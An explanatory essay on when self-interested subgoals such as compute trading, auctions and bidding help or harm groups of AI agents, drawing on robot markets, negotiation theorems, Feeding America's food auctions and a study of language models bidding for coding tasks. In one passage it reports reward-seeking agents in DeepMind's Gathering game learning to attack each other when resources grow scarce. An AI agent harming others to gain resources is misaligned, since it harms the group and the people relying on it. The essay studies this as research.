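# When self-interested subgoals such as trading resources help a group of AI agents, and when they harm it

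## Self-interest as a means to a shared goal: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. People increasingly run such agents in groups that share computing time, tools and a budget. A cooperatively motivated agent has the result of the whole group as its final goal. Such an agent may have good reason to sell computing time, bid for tasks or help only those who help back, because acting that way for a while can leave the group better off. In each case the agent is pursuing a self-interested subgoal, which is a goal of increasing its own payoff or resources as a means to some further goal. Economists, roboticists and AI researchers have studied, mostly under other names, when such subgoals improve a group's result and when they worsen it.

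### Final goal, subgoal and outward behaviour

An agent's final goal, its current subgoal and its outward behaviour can differ in how self-interested they are. Feeding America, a charity network in the United States, distributes about 300 million pounds of food a year to more than two hundred food banks. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes how, in 2005, the network replaced its central queue with daily auctions in which food banks bid for truckloads using an invented currency called shares. Someone who watched only the auction would see rivals. The subgoal is self-interested too, since each food bank wants the good truckloads without running down its shares. But the bidders largely share the final goal of getting food to people who lack it, though a director may well care most about the hungry in her own region.

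Self-interested agents can also appear to care about one another. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) trained agents to maximise their own rewards in simple video games. In a hunting game called Wolfpack, the agents with more capacity for complex strategies hunted together more often, although nothing in their training gave them any concern for one another.

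Engineers of robot teams deliberately give each robot a subgoal that differs from the team's goal. *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination* (Kalra, Zlot and colleagues, 2005) surveys an approach in which each robot acts as a self-interested trader so that the team will do its job well. Its running example is a team that must visit sites on Mars while using little energy. The designers offer up to $50 of virtual money for a visit and charge a robot $2 for every metre it travels. A robot 5 metres from a site bids $10, and a robot 10 metres away bids $20. The lower bid wins the contract, and neither robot needs to know anything about the mission as a whole.

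Kalra and colleagues list three requirements for self-interest to serve a team: an objective for the team, a utility function that each robot can evaluate without global information, and a mapping between the two. They claim that private profit improves the team's efficiency only "in a well-designed system". Dias and Stentz (2003), in *TraderBots*, likewise describe building the match between profit and team result into the rules for revenue and cost. A forum essay, *Should EA's be Superrational cooperators?*, borrows labels from game theory that are useful here: a MaxSum agent maximises everyone's combined payoff, and a MaxOwn agent maximises its own. In these terms, a TraderBots robot is a MaxOwn agent built by a designer with a MaxSum goal.

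### One hour of compute

Suppose two agents, A and B, start with five hours of computing time each. A solves 3 tasks an hour for its first four hours and 1 an hour after that, perhaps because it has finished the tasks that suit it. B solves 2 an hour however long it runs. A therefore solves 13 tasks and B solves 10, for a total of 23.

Now A sells one hour to B for a credit worth 1.5 tasks. A loses the 1 task it would have solved in its fifth hour and receives 1.5, so its account rises from 13 to 13.5. B solves 2 more tasks and pays 1.5, so its account rises from 10 to 10.5. The total rises from 23 to 24.

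Total welfare is the sum of the values that all affected parties get from an outcome; here it is the number of tasks solved. The sale is a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The credit is a side payment, meaning money or credit that changes hands to make a deal acceptable to everyone in it. Its size doesn't affect total welfare, because any price between 1 and 2 tasks would have moved the same hour to the same buyer and only divided the extra task differently.

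The agents need to compare their effectiveness at the margin, meaning what each would do with one hour more or less, rather than their averages. Over five hours A averages 2.6 tasks an hour and B averages 2, so a manager who went by averages would have wrongly moved the hour from B to A. That would have left A with 14 tasks, B with 8 and the group with 22. The agents can also use the marginal comparison to tell when to stop trading. A's fourth hour is worth 3 tasks to A and would be worth only 2 to B, so no price exists at which both would agree to move it. Trade ends at 24 tasks, which in this case is the highest total these ten hours allow.

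### Why not simply give the hour away?

If A cares about the group's total, it could hand over the hour and ask for nothing in return, and the total would still be 24. But A knows only its own rate, and sharing a goal with B does not reveal B's. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "miscoordination" for failures among agents with the same goal, and lists private information as one of the causes.

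*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) is the classic treatment of this problem. The economist Hayek argued that a single mind with all the data about needs and resources could find the best allocation by pure logic, shifting resources until each was equally valuable at the margin in all its uses. But the data are scattered among many people. Much of what they know is momentary, such as which machine is idle or which ship is half-empty, and it loses its value or its detail when someone compiles it into statistics for a central office. The decision therefore has to rest with what Hayek called the "man on the spot", and a price is enough to tell him how his choice affects everyone else. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users buy less, without having to find out whether a mine has closed or a new industry has started buying.

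Hayek also argued that even a single mind in charge of a small economy, with complete information, would attach a number to each scarce resource, which he called a "rate of equivalence". It would adjust to small changes by comparing these numbers instead of reworking the entire plan each time. On this view, a price is useful even to a planner with no self-interest, because it sums up in one figure how much the resource matters to the whole plan.

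Feeding America's old system had no such figure. An algorithm ranked the food banks by need, and staff telephoned the top-ranked one when a shipment came in, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025). That food bank might have no use for the shipment, because the ranking didn't account for what it needed that week, which also depended on what local donors had just given. Now a food bank that badly wants a load bids high. KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) reports that Prendergast's research found food banks value the donations much more than before, though he devised the system and so is not a neutral judge.

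Google tried something similar with computing power. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental market in which the company's engineering teams bid for long-term quotas of processors, memory and disk. Each team listed the bundles that would serve it equally well and the most it would pay. A program then raised the price of every resource for which demand exceeded supply, until no excess demand was left. With around 100 bidders and 100 resources, this took a few minutes. In the preliminary results, teams moved from congested clusters to emptier ones. Some teams instead paid a large premium to stay. This showed that moving would have taken them a great deal of engineering work, which an operator setting quotas centrally would have struggled to learn.

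Not every group needs a price. With two agents and one hour, B could report "2 tasks" and A could compare that with its own 1, so the payment would add nothing. Software agents can also exchange far more detail, with far less effort, than the businessmen Hayek had in mind, so how much of his argument applies to them is an open question. The case for a price is stronger when there are many agents and resources, and when circumstances change faster than anyone can collect reports. Kalra and colleagues similarly say that central planning suits small teams in stable surroundings but becomes intractable and slow to react in large teams. A currency also makes an agent weigh its current request against later ones. In a scenario from *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), two AI assistants want the same holiday booking for their users. One gives up the booking for a fee,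 and later spends the fee on a request that matters more to its user.

The history of resource markets in computing is a reason for some caution. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed in *Why Markets Could (But Don’t Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that computer scientists had returned to the idea every few years, but it had not caught on in practice.

### Getting honest bids

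Someone still has to find the price, usually through an auction. *Incentive Engineering* proposes auctioning each slice of a processor's time, so that a program with an urgent task can show its urgency by bidding more. This works only if bids reflect what the time is worth to the bidder, which they don't in the most familiar kind of auction.

In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid, an agent that bids its full value gains nothing by winning. So it bids less, by an amount that depends on what it expects the others to bid. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, Vickrey worked out a simple case in which N bidders each have a value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If every bidder bids (N − 1)/N of its value (half, when there are two bidders), the result is an equilibrium, meaning that no bidder can gain by changing only its own bid. The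 bidder with the highest value still wins, because all of them lower their bids by the same proportion. When bidders have different expectations of one another, or misjudge how far to lower their bids, the item can go to an agent that values it less.

Vickrey's remedy was the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three agents want a spare hour of compute that is worth 6 tasks to one of them, 4 to another and 3 to the last, and all bid honestly. The agent that values the hour at 6 wins and pays 4. Had it bid 5, it would still have won and paid 4, because its own bid never sets the price it pays. Had it bid 3.5, it would have lost the hour and missed a gain of 2. If the agent that values the hour at 4 overbids at 7, it wins but pays 6, a loss of 2. An agent can therefore never do better than bidding its true value, whatever the others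 do, and it doesn't need to guess their values. Vickrey also showed that if the winner paid the third-highest bid instead, agents would start to bid above their values.

Maskin notes that the rule gives the good to the buyer who values it most when values are private, which means roughly that an agent's value does not depend on what other bidders know. The bidders must also not collude. If the agent who values the good at 4 takes a bribe to stay out of the auction above, the price drops to 3. The rule also works poorly for bundles. Stokely and colleagues rejected its general form for Google's market because it takes too long to compute and does not produce one clear price per resource.

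Even cooperatively motivated agents, which have no wish to deceive each other, can need the second-price rule. Kalra and colleagues point out that if designers build robots to be truthful, first-price and second-price rules lead to the same allocation. But an agent that has taken up the subgoal of increasing its own credits has a reason to shade its bids, whatever its final goal, and the second-price rule removes that reason. Mixed groups need the rule more. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* describes a shared computer system in which some users report the value of their tasks honestly and others exaggerate. The exaggerators lower the system's efficiency and give the honest users a motive to start exaggerating.

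Even an honest bid measures value only in the auction's currency, so without some correction, giving the food to the highest bidder may not add the most to total welfare. A poor food bank might need a truckload of food more than any other and lose it because it has too few shares. Feeding America deals with this outside the auction by giving food banks in higher-poverty areas more shares and letting small ones borrow, KBIA reports.

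### When the local account leaves something out

Suppose a third agent, C, uses the same storage system as A and B. B's extra hour slows the storage down, so C completes 2 fewer tasks. A and B each still gain 0.5 from the sale, so it remains a good deal for both of them. But the group gains 1 task and loses 2, which leaves it 1 task worse off than without the sale.

C's loss is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone who takes no part in the decision. If A and B are cooperatively motivated and know about C's loss, they should call off the sale. But they may well not know. Hayek's premise is now a problem for them, because C's slowdown is a local fact that only C can observe, and the price A and B agree on doesn't reflect it. One repair is to charge B 2 tasks for the burden on the storage system, which removes B's gain from the hour and so its reason to buy. Another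 is to give C a veto. No side payment could then satisfy all three, because there is only 1 task of gain to compensate for a loss of 2.

When an agent gains by pursuing a self-interested subgoal, the group as a whole may not gain, even if everyone affected is part of the deal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two agents each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice.

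| Choices | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only the first defects | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Only the second defects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that considers only its own payoff should defect, because defecting gets it 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both defecting is the only equilibrium, and each agent then gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. This is the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

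In the same table, an agent that wants to maximise the group's total payoff cooperates whatever the other does, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other defects. Two cooperatively motivated agents therefore face a dilemma only if they adopt the subgoal of maximising their own payoffs. Both then defect, and the total falls from 6 to 2. (Repeated play can change this, because a defector then risks losing future cooperation.) In the sale of the compute hour, the same subgoal raised the total.

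Sometimes a single feature of the environment determines whether self-interest helps or harms a group. Leibo and colleagues also trained their reward-seeking agents on a game called Gathering, in which two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. Firing earns no reward directly. While apples were plentiful, the agents collected as many as they could and left each other alone. As the researchers reduced the supply, the agents learned to fire the beam at each other.

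## Trading scarce resources within a group

The sale of the compute hour raised the group's total because the deal benefited both agents. In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006) prove that a long series of such deals, each made by agents considering only their own gain, will bring a group to its best possible allocation, under simple assumptions that are often hard to meet.

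### The model

A group has at least two agents and a finite number of indivisible resources. Only one agent can hold each resource, so an allocation specifies which agent holds which resources. Each agent assigns a numerical value to every bundle of resources it might hold. A deal changes the allocation and can involve any number of agents and resources at once.

A deal can include payments. Let g be the change in the value of an agent's bundle and p the amount the agent pays, which is negative if it receives money. The payments of all agents sum to zero. An agent accepts a deal only if g is greater than p, so it must pay less than it gains or receive more than it loses. The exception is an agent whose bundle stays the same, which may accept a deal in which it pays and receives nothing. Endriss and colleagues call agents that follow this rule "myopic" because they judge each deal on its own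 and never take a loss now for a later gain.

Total welfare then depends only on how much the agents value their bundles, because the amount of money in the group never changes.

### Why acceptable deals lead to the best allocation

The proof relies on the fact that some set of payments makes a deal acceptable to all its parties if and only if the deal raises total welfare.

If every party accepts, each party's gain g is greater than its payment p. Summed over the whole group, with zeros for the agents that take no part, the gains therefore exceed the payments. The payments sum to zero, so the group's total has risen.

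Suppose a deal would raise the total by S in a group of n agents. Each agent pays its own gain minus S/n. The gains sum to S and the n deductions sum to S, so the payments sum to zero, as they must. Every agent comes out ahead by S/n, so the deal is acceptable to everyone.

An agent that considers only its own gain thus approves the same deals as one that considers the group's gain, provided that someone works out suitable payments. This is about the best case for a cooperatively motivated agent to adopt a self-interested subgoal, because it loses nothing by following the selfish rule.

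The main theorem is that any sequence of acceptable deals ends at the highest possible total. Each deal raises the total, so the group can never return to an allocation it has left, and trading must eventually stop because there are only finitely many allocations. It can't stop before reaching the best allocation, because moving there would raise the total, and some set of payments would therefore make that move acceptable to everyone. Sandholm, a computer scientist, first proved this in 1998, for agents that reassign tasks among themselves to reduce the total cost.

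The theorem is useful because it holds for any sequence of good deals. The agents can start with whichever ones they notice, and no early deal can prevent them from reaching the best allocation. If they run out of time halfway, the group keeps what it has gained so far. Endriss and colleagues concede that the result can look trivial, because one deal of unlimited size could reach the optimum directly. But somebody would have to find that deal, and ten agents with twenty items have 10<sup>20</sup> possible allocations.

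### Why small deals can get stuck

Trading goes wrong if the agents can move only one item at a time. In an example from Endriss and colleagues, two agents value two items, x and y, as follows.

| Bundle | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| x only | 2 | 3 |
| y only | 3 | 3 |
| x and y | 7 | 8 |

Agent 1 starts with both items, so the total value is 7. If it sells only x, it keeps y, which is worth 3 to it. It loses 4 in value and agent 2 gains 3, so the total falls to 6. If it sells only y, it loses 5 and agent 2 again gains 3, so the total falls to 5. No price makes either sale acceptable to both agents. But if agent 1 sells both items together, it loses 7 and agent 2 gains 8, so the total rises to 8. At a price of 7.5, each agent gains 0.5.

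Here the selfish rule does harm the group. Two agents that cared about the total and knew these values could raise it from 7 to 8 in two steps, because they would accept a temporary fall to 6. Agents that insist on a profit from every deal can't do this unless they put both steps into one contract.

Sandholm classified contracts by how items move between agents. The simplest passes a single item from one agent to another, as in the Contract Net protocol, a 1980 scheme for assigning tasks to programs. A cluster contract passes several items together, as x and y required. In a swap, two agents exchange one item each. A multiagent contract involves three or more agents, each of which may pass one item to each of the others. A combined contract allows any mixture of these.

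Sometimes a group can complete more tasks only through a deal among three or more agents. Suppose that agent 1 can run its work only on machine b, agent 2 on b or c, and agent 3 on c or a. Each agent completes one task if it has a machine it can use, and extra machines don't let it complete more. Agent 1 starts with a, agent 2 with b and agent 3 with c, so agents 2 and 3 complete their tasks and agent 1 is idle. All three can work only if b goes to agent 1, c to agent 2 and a to agent 3. Any deal between just two agents leaves the total at 2 or lowers it, so no pair has a gain to share.

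Endriss and colleagues, building on Sandholm, show that any deal that doesn't split into separate deals between separate sets of agents can be the only route to the optimum, given certain valuations and a certain starting allocation. This is true even when every agent only sorts bundles into good and bad. So a trading system that limits the size or shape of deals can't guarantee that agents will reach the optimum, even if they have unlimited time to compute.

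One-item deals are enough to reach the highest total value when valuations are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its items' separate values. The total is then the sum of each item's value to the agent holding it. If the total could be higher, at least one item is held by an agent that values it less than another agent does, and selling it to that other agent raises the total. If items instead fall into groups of at most k and gain value from each other only within a group, deals of up to k items are enough. A designer who knows which resources work together, such as a processor and its memory, can let agents trade those as a set and trade everything else one item at a time.

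### Trading without money

Without payments, agents are much less certain to make trades that benefit the group. Suppose agent 1 holds an item worth 4 to it and 7 to agent 2. Moving the item to agent 2 would raise the group's total value by 3, and a price of 5.5 would leave both agents better off. Without money, agent 1 refuses to give up the item, and the total stays at 4.

For this setting, Endriss and colleagues relax the acceptance rule slightly. An agent now agrees to any deal that leaves it no worse off, provided that at least one agent gains. They prove that any sequence of such deals ends at a Pareto optimal allocation, meaning that no further Pareto improvement is possible. This guarantee is much weaker. If agent 1 keeps its item, the allocation is Pareto optimal because any change would hurt agent 1, but the total is 4 when it could be 7. A cooperative agent 1 that knew both values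 would hand the item over, so in this case the selfish rule lowers the group's total by 3.

The gap closes when each item is worth 1 to an agent that needs it and 0 to one that doesn't, and an agent's total is the sum of these values. An agent then loses nothing by giving away items it can't use, and one-item gifts lead to the group's highest total value without any currency. A team of programs that each need certain files for a fixed plan is probably close to this case.

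### What the theorem depends on

In the proof, the whole group's gain from a deal is the sum of the gains of the parties to it. This is correct only if the value each agent gets depends solely on the resources it holds, which was not true when the sale of a compute hour slowed down a third agent.

Buyers also need enough money. Agent 2 must pay more than 7 to get x and y. If it has only 5, the group's total value stays at 7 when it could be 8. In the worst case, an agent needs almost as much money as it stands to gain from the whole negotiation. Endriss and colleagues themselves question the assumption that money is unlimited while every other resource is scarce.

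They further assume that bargaining never prevents a sale that would help both agents. But if agent 2 claims that x and y are worth only 7.2 to it, while agent 1 insists on 7.6, such a sale may fail. They also assume that every agent knows what a bundle is worth to it, which rules out agents that misjudge their own ability.

The theorem also covers only the group's total welfare. To make the worst-off agent as well off as possible, agents must instead follow the rule of accepting a deal only if it raises the lowest welfare among the parties. Endriss and colleagues prove that any sequence of such deals ends with the worst-off agent as well off as it can be. An agent following this rule must sometimes take a loss to help a worse-off one, so it is no longer pursuing a self-interested subgoal.

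### When the highest bidder is not the most effective

The model also assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to every agent. Each agent subtracts its payment from its gain, and the proof adds up the results across agents, which makes sense only under this assumption. When money is worth more to some agents than to others, the highest bidder may not be the most effective user, as with the poor food bank that is short of shares.

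Suppose two agents bid for the same hour of compute. The first would complete 6 tasks with the hour, but it has few credits and could complete 3 tasks with each credit elsewhere, so it bids at most 2 credits. The second would complete only 2 tasks with the hour, but it has so many credits that gaining or losing one changes its output by only half a task, so it bids up to 4 and wins. Moving the hour to the first agent, with no other change, would let the group complete 4 more tasks. But the second agent will never sell the hour to the first, because it wants at least 4 credits and the first will offer at most 2.

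How much this matters depends on how the second agent got its credits. If it earned them by being good at this kind of work, its wealth is at least some evidence that it will use the hour well. Its bid is little evidence of that if the credits came from a lucky first assignment or a generous owner.

Trading rules alone can't fully direct resources to the agents that need them most. *Targeting Without Transfers* (Tokarski, 2026) studies how to allocate different kinds of goods among recipients who can't bring in money of their own. Suppose one agent values two goods at 6 and 3, and another values them at 2 and 1. The first agent has three times the need, but both value the first good twice as much as the second. They therefore rank every possible offer in the same order and choose the same thing from any menu, so their choices don't show which agent needs the goods more. Someone outside the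 market has to judge that and set the agents' budgets accordingly.

### Food banks that bid with artificial money

To run its market for donated food, Feeding America had to decide how much each food bank could spend and how they would all bid.

Under the old queue, Feeding America estimated each food bank's need with a number called the Goal Factor, based roughly on how many poor people lived in its area. The queue was meant to provide an equal number of pounds of food per client, and by that standard it worked. Prendergast finds that a food bank with a 1% higher Goal Factor received 1.01% more pounds. But the queue treated all pounds alike, and it ignored the food that food banks got from elsewhere, which was roughly three-quarters of their supply.

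The rules also gave a food bank four to six hours to accept or refuse a load, and refusing counted against its place in the queue just as accepting did. *How to actually feed America* (Sutton, 2025) reports that the head of the Food Bank of Alaska once had to choose between paying $5,000 to ship buckets of pickles she didn't want and losing her turn.

The committee that designed the replacement had eight food bank directors, three of the network's staff and four University of Chicago academics, including Prendergast. One of the directors, John Arnold, told Prendergast at the start, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank," but he later became one of the market's most enthusiastic users.

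The committee rejected real money because it would have favoured food banks that were good at raising funds or had wealthy neighbours. Instead, Feeding America gave out shares in proportion to the Goal Factor, and food banks can spend them only on food in the auctions. Every night it returns the spent shares to all the food banks, again in proportion to need. If they spend 10,000 shares in a day, a food bank with 2% of the total Goal Factor gets 200 back. Feeding America also adjusts the number of shares to the supply of food, so that prices stay steady and past prices are a useful guide. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016) uses a model of the market to show that giving food banks equal shares per client, and returning spent shares on the same basis, leads to an efficient distribution if no food bank is large enough to move prices.

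Bidding closes at noon and at four each day. Each food bank submits sealed bids, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. Prendergast had argued for a second-price auction, but the rest of the committee thought simplicity mattered more. A food bank can save its shares for another day, and it can auction food it doesn't need and keep the proceeds. It can also bid below zero, down to −2,000 shares, earning shares for taking away something nobody wants.

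### What the food market achieved

In the first years of bidding, from 2005 to 2011, a food bank could get 49 pounds of fresh produce for the price of one pound of cereal. Prendergast explains that local donors already gave food banks so much produce that another pound was worth almost nothing to them.

Food banks with rich local supplies bought small amounts of sought-after food or left shares unspent, which lowered prices for the others. Those with poor supplies bought in bulk and got 66% more of the cheaper foods and 10% more of the expensive ones than they had under the queue. Prendergast had no records of the food banks' stocks, so he inferred from their purchases which ones had poor supplies.

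Prendergast (2022), in the published version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, and that food banks saved another $16 million by getting food from closer by. Such estimates depend heavily on the model used. In a September 2016 draft, he put the gain at the equivalent of 45 to 170 million pounds of food a year, and two months later he put it at about 260 million. Donations also rose by over 100 million pounds. The timing suggests that the market helped, since supply jumped by 50 million pounds in the market's first seven months, but there was no similar network without a market for comparison.

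Altmann, an economist who had no part in the design, estimated a larger gain in *Choice by Design*. He used winning and losing bids from 2014 to 2017 to estimate what each food bank needed and when, then simulated the old queue with the same needs. He found that the market helped food banks as much as a 32.7% increase in the amount of food would have. About 36% of the gain came from letting food banks signal how much they wanted a load. Another 48% came from offering the day's loads together instead of one after another, so that food banks could see what else was on offer before committing. An organiser could show everyone the day's loads without inventing a currency, so some of the gain may depend less on prices than it first appears, although Altmann measured this effect within auctions.

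Prendergast names two conditions that helped. Over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that finds nothing it wants can wait. Food banks also expect to be around for years, which gives them a reason to save shares. Software agents whose group disbands after one job would lack that reason and might spend their last credits on things they barely need.

### Did small food banks lose out?

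The directors feared that large food banks, with dozens of staff, would outbid and outmanoeuvre the small ones. Several rules were meant to prevent this. Bids were sealed and all loads were listed at least two hours ahead, so nobody could win by watching the screen until the last second. Small food banks could borrow shares without interest and repay them from later allotments. They could also split a truckload with others in a joint bid, or have Feeding America's staff bid for them. A committee was available to hear complaints.

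Food banks used some of these protections far more than others. Between 2008 and 2011, about 11% of winning bids involved credit, and no more than 2% were joint bids. Among food banks that qualified for credit, almost a quarter of winning bids involved it. Food banks let someone else bid for them only to cover holidays, and the complaints committee had never met by the time of Prendergast's 2017 article.

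The results mostly favored small food banks. Prendergast reports that they obtained 72% more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. A food bank with 10% more measured need had received 10% more pounds under the queue but received only 4.3% more under the market, because large food banks bought better food or saved their shares. Altmann estimates that 87.9% of food banks were better off on average and that none was worse off by a statistically significant amount.

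Budgets can still decide who gets a particular load. In November 2025, after a government shutdown had disrupted supplies of baby formula, a food bank in Missouri bid for a truckload. A New York food bank won it for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had in its account, Marketplace reports. This may have been the right outcome, because a food bank that serves more poor people is supposed to have more shares. But a truckload of formula feeds the same number of babies in either place, and we can't tell from the bids alone where the shortage was worse.

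Tokarski argues that Feeding America could do better than giving food banks different budgets in a single market. An organiser that can observe differences between groups can generally improve the allocation by reserving more of each good for the groups that value it unusually highly. He also suggests discounts on mixed bundles of food. Food banks with little local supply are less particular about what they get, so they would be the ones to accept bundles, revealing some need that doesn't show up in ordinary bids. Bundling would create some waste, since food banks would receive items that others wanted more. These proposals come from a theoretical model, and the bundles help only if the less choosy food banks are the needier ones.

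## Coding agents that bid for tasks

Endriss and colleagues assumed that every agent knows what a bundle of resources is worth to it. An agent that bids for a task similarly needs to know whether it can complete the task and what the attempt will cost. A second-price auction removes its reason to lie about either, but an honest agent that overestimates its ability can still win work that another agent would have done better. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether large language models, which power today's coding assistants, can estimate their own abilities and costs accurately enough for a market to send work to the most effective one.

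### A cheap agent and an expensive one

Fradkin and Krishnan start from a model with one buyer and two agents, one cheap and one expensive. The expensive agent is more capable on average, but on a given task either may be the only one that can succeed. Each agent inspects the task before bidding and learns whether it can complete the work. The buyer pays only for success, so an agent that expects to fail doesn't bid, and one that expects to succeed can bid as low as its cost. The cheap agent gets the task whenever it can do it, the expensive agent gets it when the cheap one would fail and it would succeed, and no one gets it when both would fail.

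Suppose a completed task is worth 10, and an attempt costs the cheap agent 1 and the expensive agent 4. The table gives the value of the result minus the cost of all attempts.

| Who is able to do the task | Probability | Market | Cheap agent only | Expensive agent only | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cheap agent | 0.1 | 9 | 9 | −4 | 5 |
| Only the expensive agent | 0.3 | 6 | −1 | 6 | 5 |
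| Both | 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Average | | 7.2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

In every row, the market does at least as well as each alternative. Fradkin and Krishnan prove this for any task worth more than the expensive attempt costs. The market is strictly better if there is any chance that the alternative would pick the wrong agent, pay for two attempts when one would be enough, or pay for an attempt that cannot succeed.

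They do not compare the market with another simple rule, trying the cheap agent first and calling the expensive one only if the first fails. In this example, the rule completes 90% of tasks at an average cost of 2.6, for a result of 6.4. This gives most of the market's advantage without requiring either agent to know anything about itself. But the buyer must be able to check the first attempt, which is easy for code that comes with tests and hard for something like a market forecast.

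The market's result depends heavily on how well the agents judge their own chances of success. If the cheap agent wrongly believes that it can do everything, it wins every task and the average falls from 7.2 to 5, which is what the buyer would get by always hiring it. The agents must know something about their chances that the buyer doesn't, though they don't need perfect foresight.

### What the models expected of themselves

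Fradkin and Krishnan used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Each task comes with tests that show whether a fix works. Six models read each problem's description and estimated how likely they were to solve it in one attempt and how many tokens (the small pieces of text providers charge by) they would use. The researchers compared these forecasts with actual attempts, in which the models could run code and revise their work.

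| Model | Average stated success | Actual success | Simulated auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
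| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

The models had similar success rates, between 75% and 81%, but their stated chances of success ranged from 61% to 93%. The two Claude models were the best calibrated on average, meaning that their stated chances most closely matched how often they succeeded. They were also the only models whose forecasts did better than giving the same base rate for every task.

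Their token estimates were worse. Gemini estimated that it would use about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which came closer than most, used more than twice as many as it estimated. *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, an essay by Krishnan and Fradkin, reports that the median estimate was a fifth of actual use. A buyer who relied on these estimates would badly misjudge the cost of an attempt.

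### From forecasts to bids

The last three columns of the table come from a simulation. Fradkin and Krishnan turned each forecast into the lowest bid at which the model would expect to break even, assuming that it pays a $2 penalty for failing:

bid = (token cost + $2 × (1 − stated probability of success)) / stated probability of success

With a token cost of $0.05, a model that is 90% sure of success bids $0.28, and one that is 60% sure bids $1.42. The simulation then randomly drew the buyer's maximum price from between $0 and $1. If the model's bid was lower, it won the task at that maximum price. The full-information column shows what a model would earn if it knew which tasks it could solve and declined the rest.

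GPT-5.2 earned $0.006 a task when it could have earned $0.385, but much of this gap is due to the penalty. Given the penalty and a maximum price of $1, a model that estimates its chance of success at less than two-thirds can never win an auction, whatever its token cost. GPT-5.2's average estimate was 63%, so its bids were too high in nearly every auction, even though it would usually have done the work well.

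Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions because it was the most confident, though it was no better at the tasks than Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. Its reported profit probably does not include the full penalties for failure. If Gemini's failures were spread evenly over the auctions it won, penalties would have cost it about $0.33 a task and left it with less than $0.10, which is below the reported figure.

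The simulation doesn't show how often a market would choose the right worker, because each auction had only one model, bidding against a random price. The models also didn't choose their own bids. If they had, they might have allowed for their own uncertainty or tried to outguess the buyer.

### Telling the models their own record

Fradkin and Krishnan also tried giving each model a short card about its past performance before it made its forecast. On one task, the card for Claude Opus 4.5 showed that it had solved 81.5% of the other tasks, compared with the 76.6% it had predicted, and that it typically used 2.4 times as many tokens as it expected. The card also included the model's record on 21 other tasks from the same software project.

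The cards raised the six models' average stated success rate from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%, but average profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. The cards also shifted winning bids from Gemini towards OpenAI's models.

This result makes sense because good average calibration earns only part of the available profit in this auction. Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one. Leaving token costs aside, it bids $0.50, wins half the auctions and earns an average of $0.10 a task. A model with the same ability that knows which tasks it will solve earns $0.40. A model that has learned only its own average therefore gets a quarter of what is available, and the rest depends on distinguishing the tasks it will solve from those it won't. As Krishnan puts it, when one agent reports 90% confidence and another reports 60%, the difference has to predict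 which is more likely to solve that particular task.

### Bidding for real work

In another experiment, the same six models bid against each other for 50 of the tasks. Each model named a price and its chance of success. A program scored each bid using these two numbers, the expected cost, and a penalty for failure, which was larger for models that claimed more certainty. It gave the task to the highest-scoring model. If that model failed, a different one made a second attempt.

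The market solved 29 of the 50 tasks, while GPT-5.2 working alone in the same setup, also with two tries, solved 24. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.3), and the market had the advantage of six different models. The market also used about a third more tokens in total, partly because several models had to read each task before work on it began.

To separate the effect of bidding from that of variety, Fradkin and Krishnan kept the six models but replaced the auction with a central router, another language model (GPT-5.2-pro) that assigned each task. The router read the task descriptions and information about the workers' identities, likely costs and reputations. It solved 27 tasks, while a rerun of the market under matched conditions solved 23. The researchers attribute the market's poor result in the rerun mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively and crowded out better-suited models.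 When they gave the bidders their past records and told them to raise their forecasts only on direct evidence that a task was easier than usual, the market solved 28.

None of these differences is reliable. The same market solved 29 tasks in one run and 23 in another, a wider gap than the router's lead. The experiment shows no sign that bidding helped, but it is too small to establish that routing was better. Fradkin and Krishnan acknowledge this and base their main claims on the forecasts instead.

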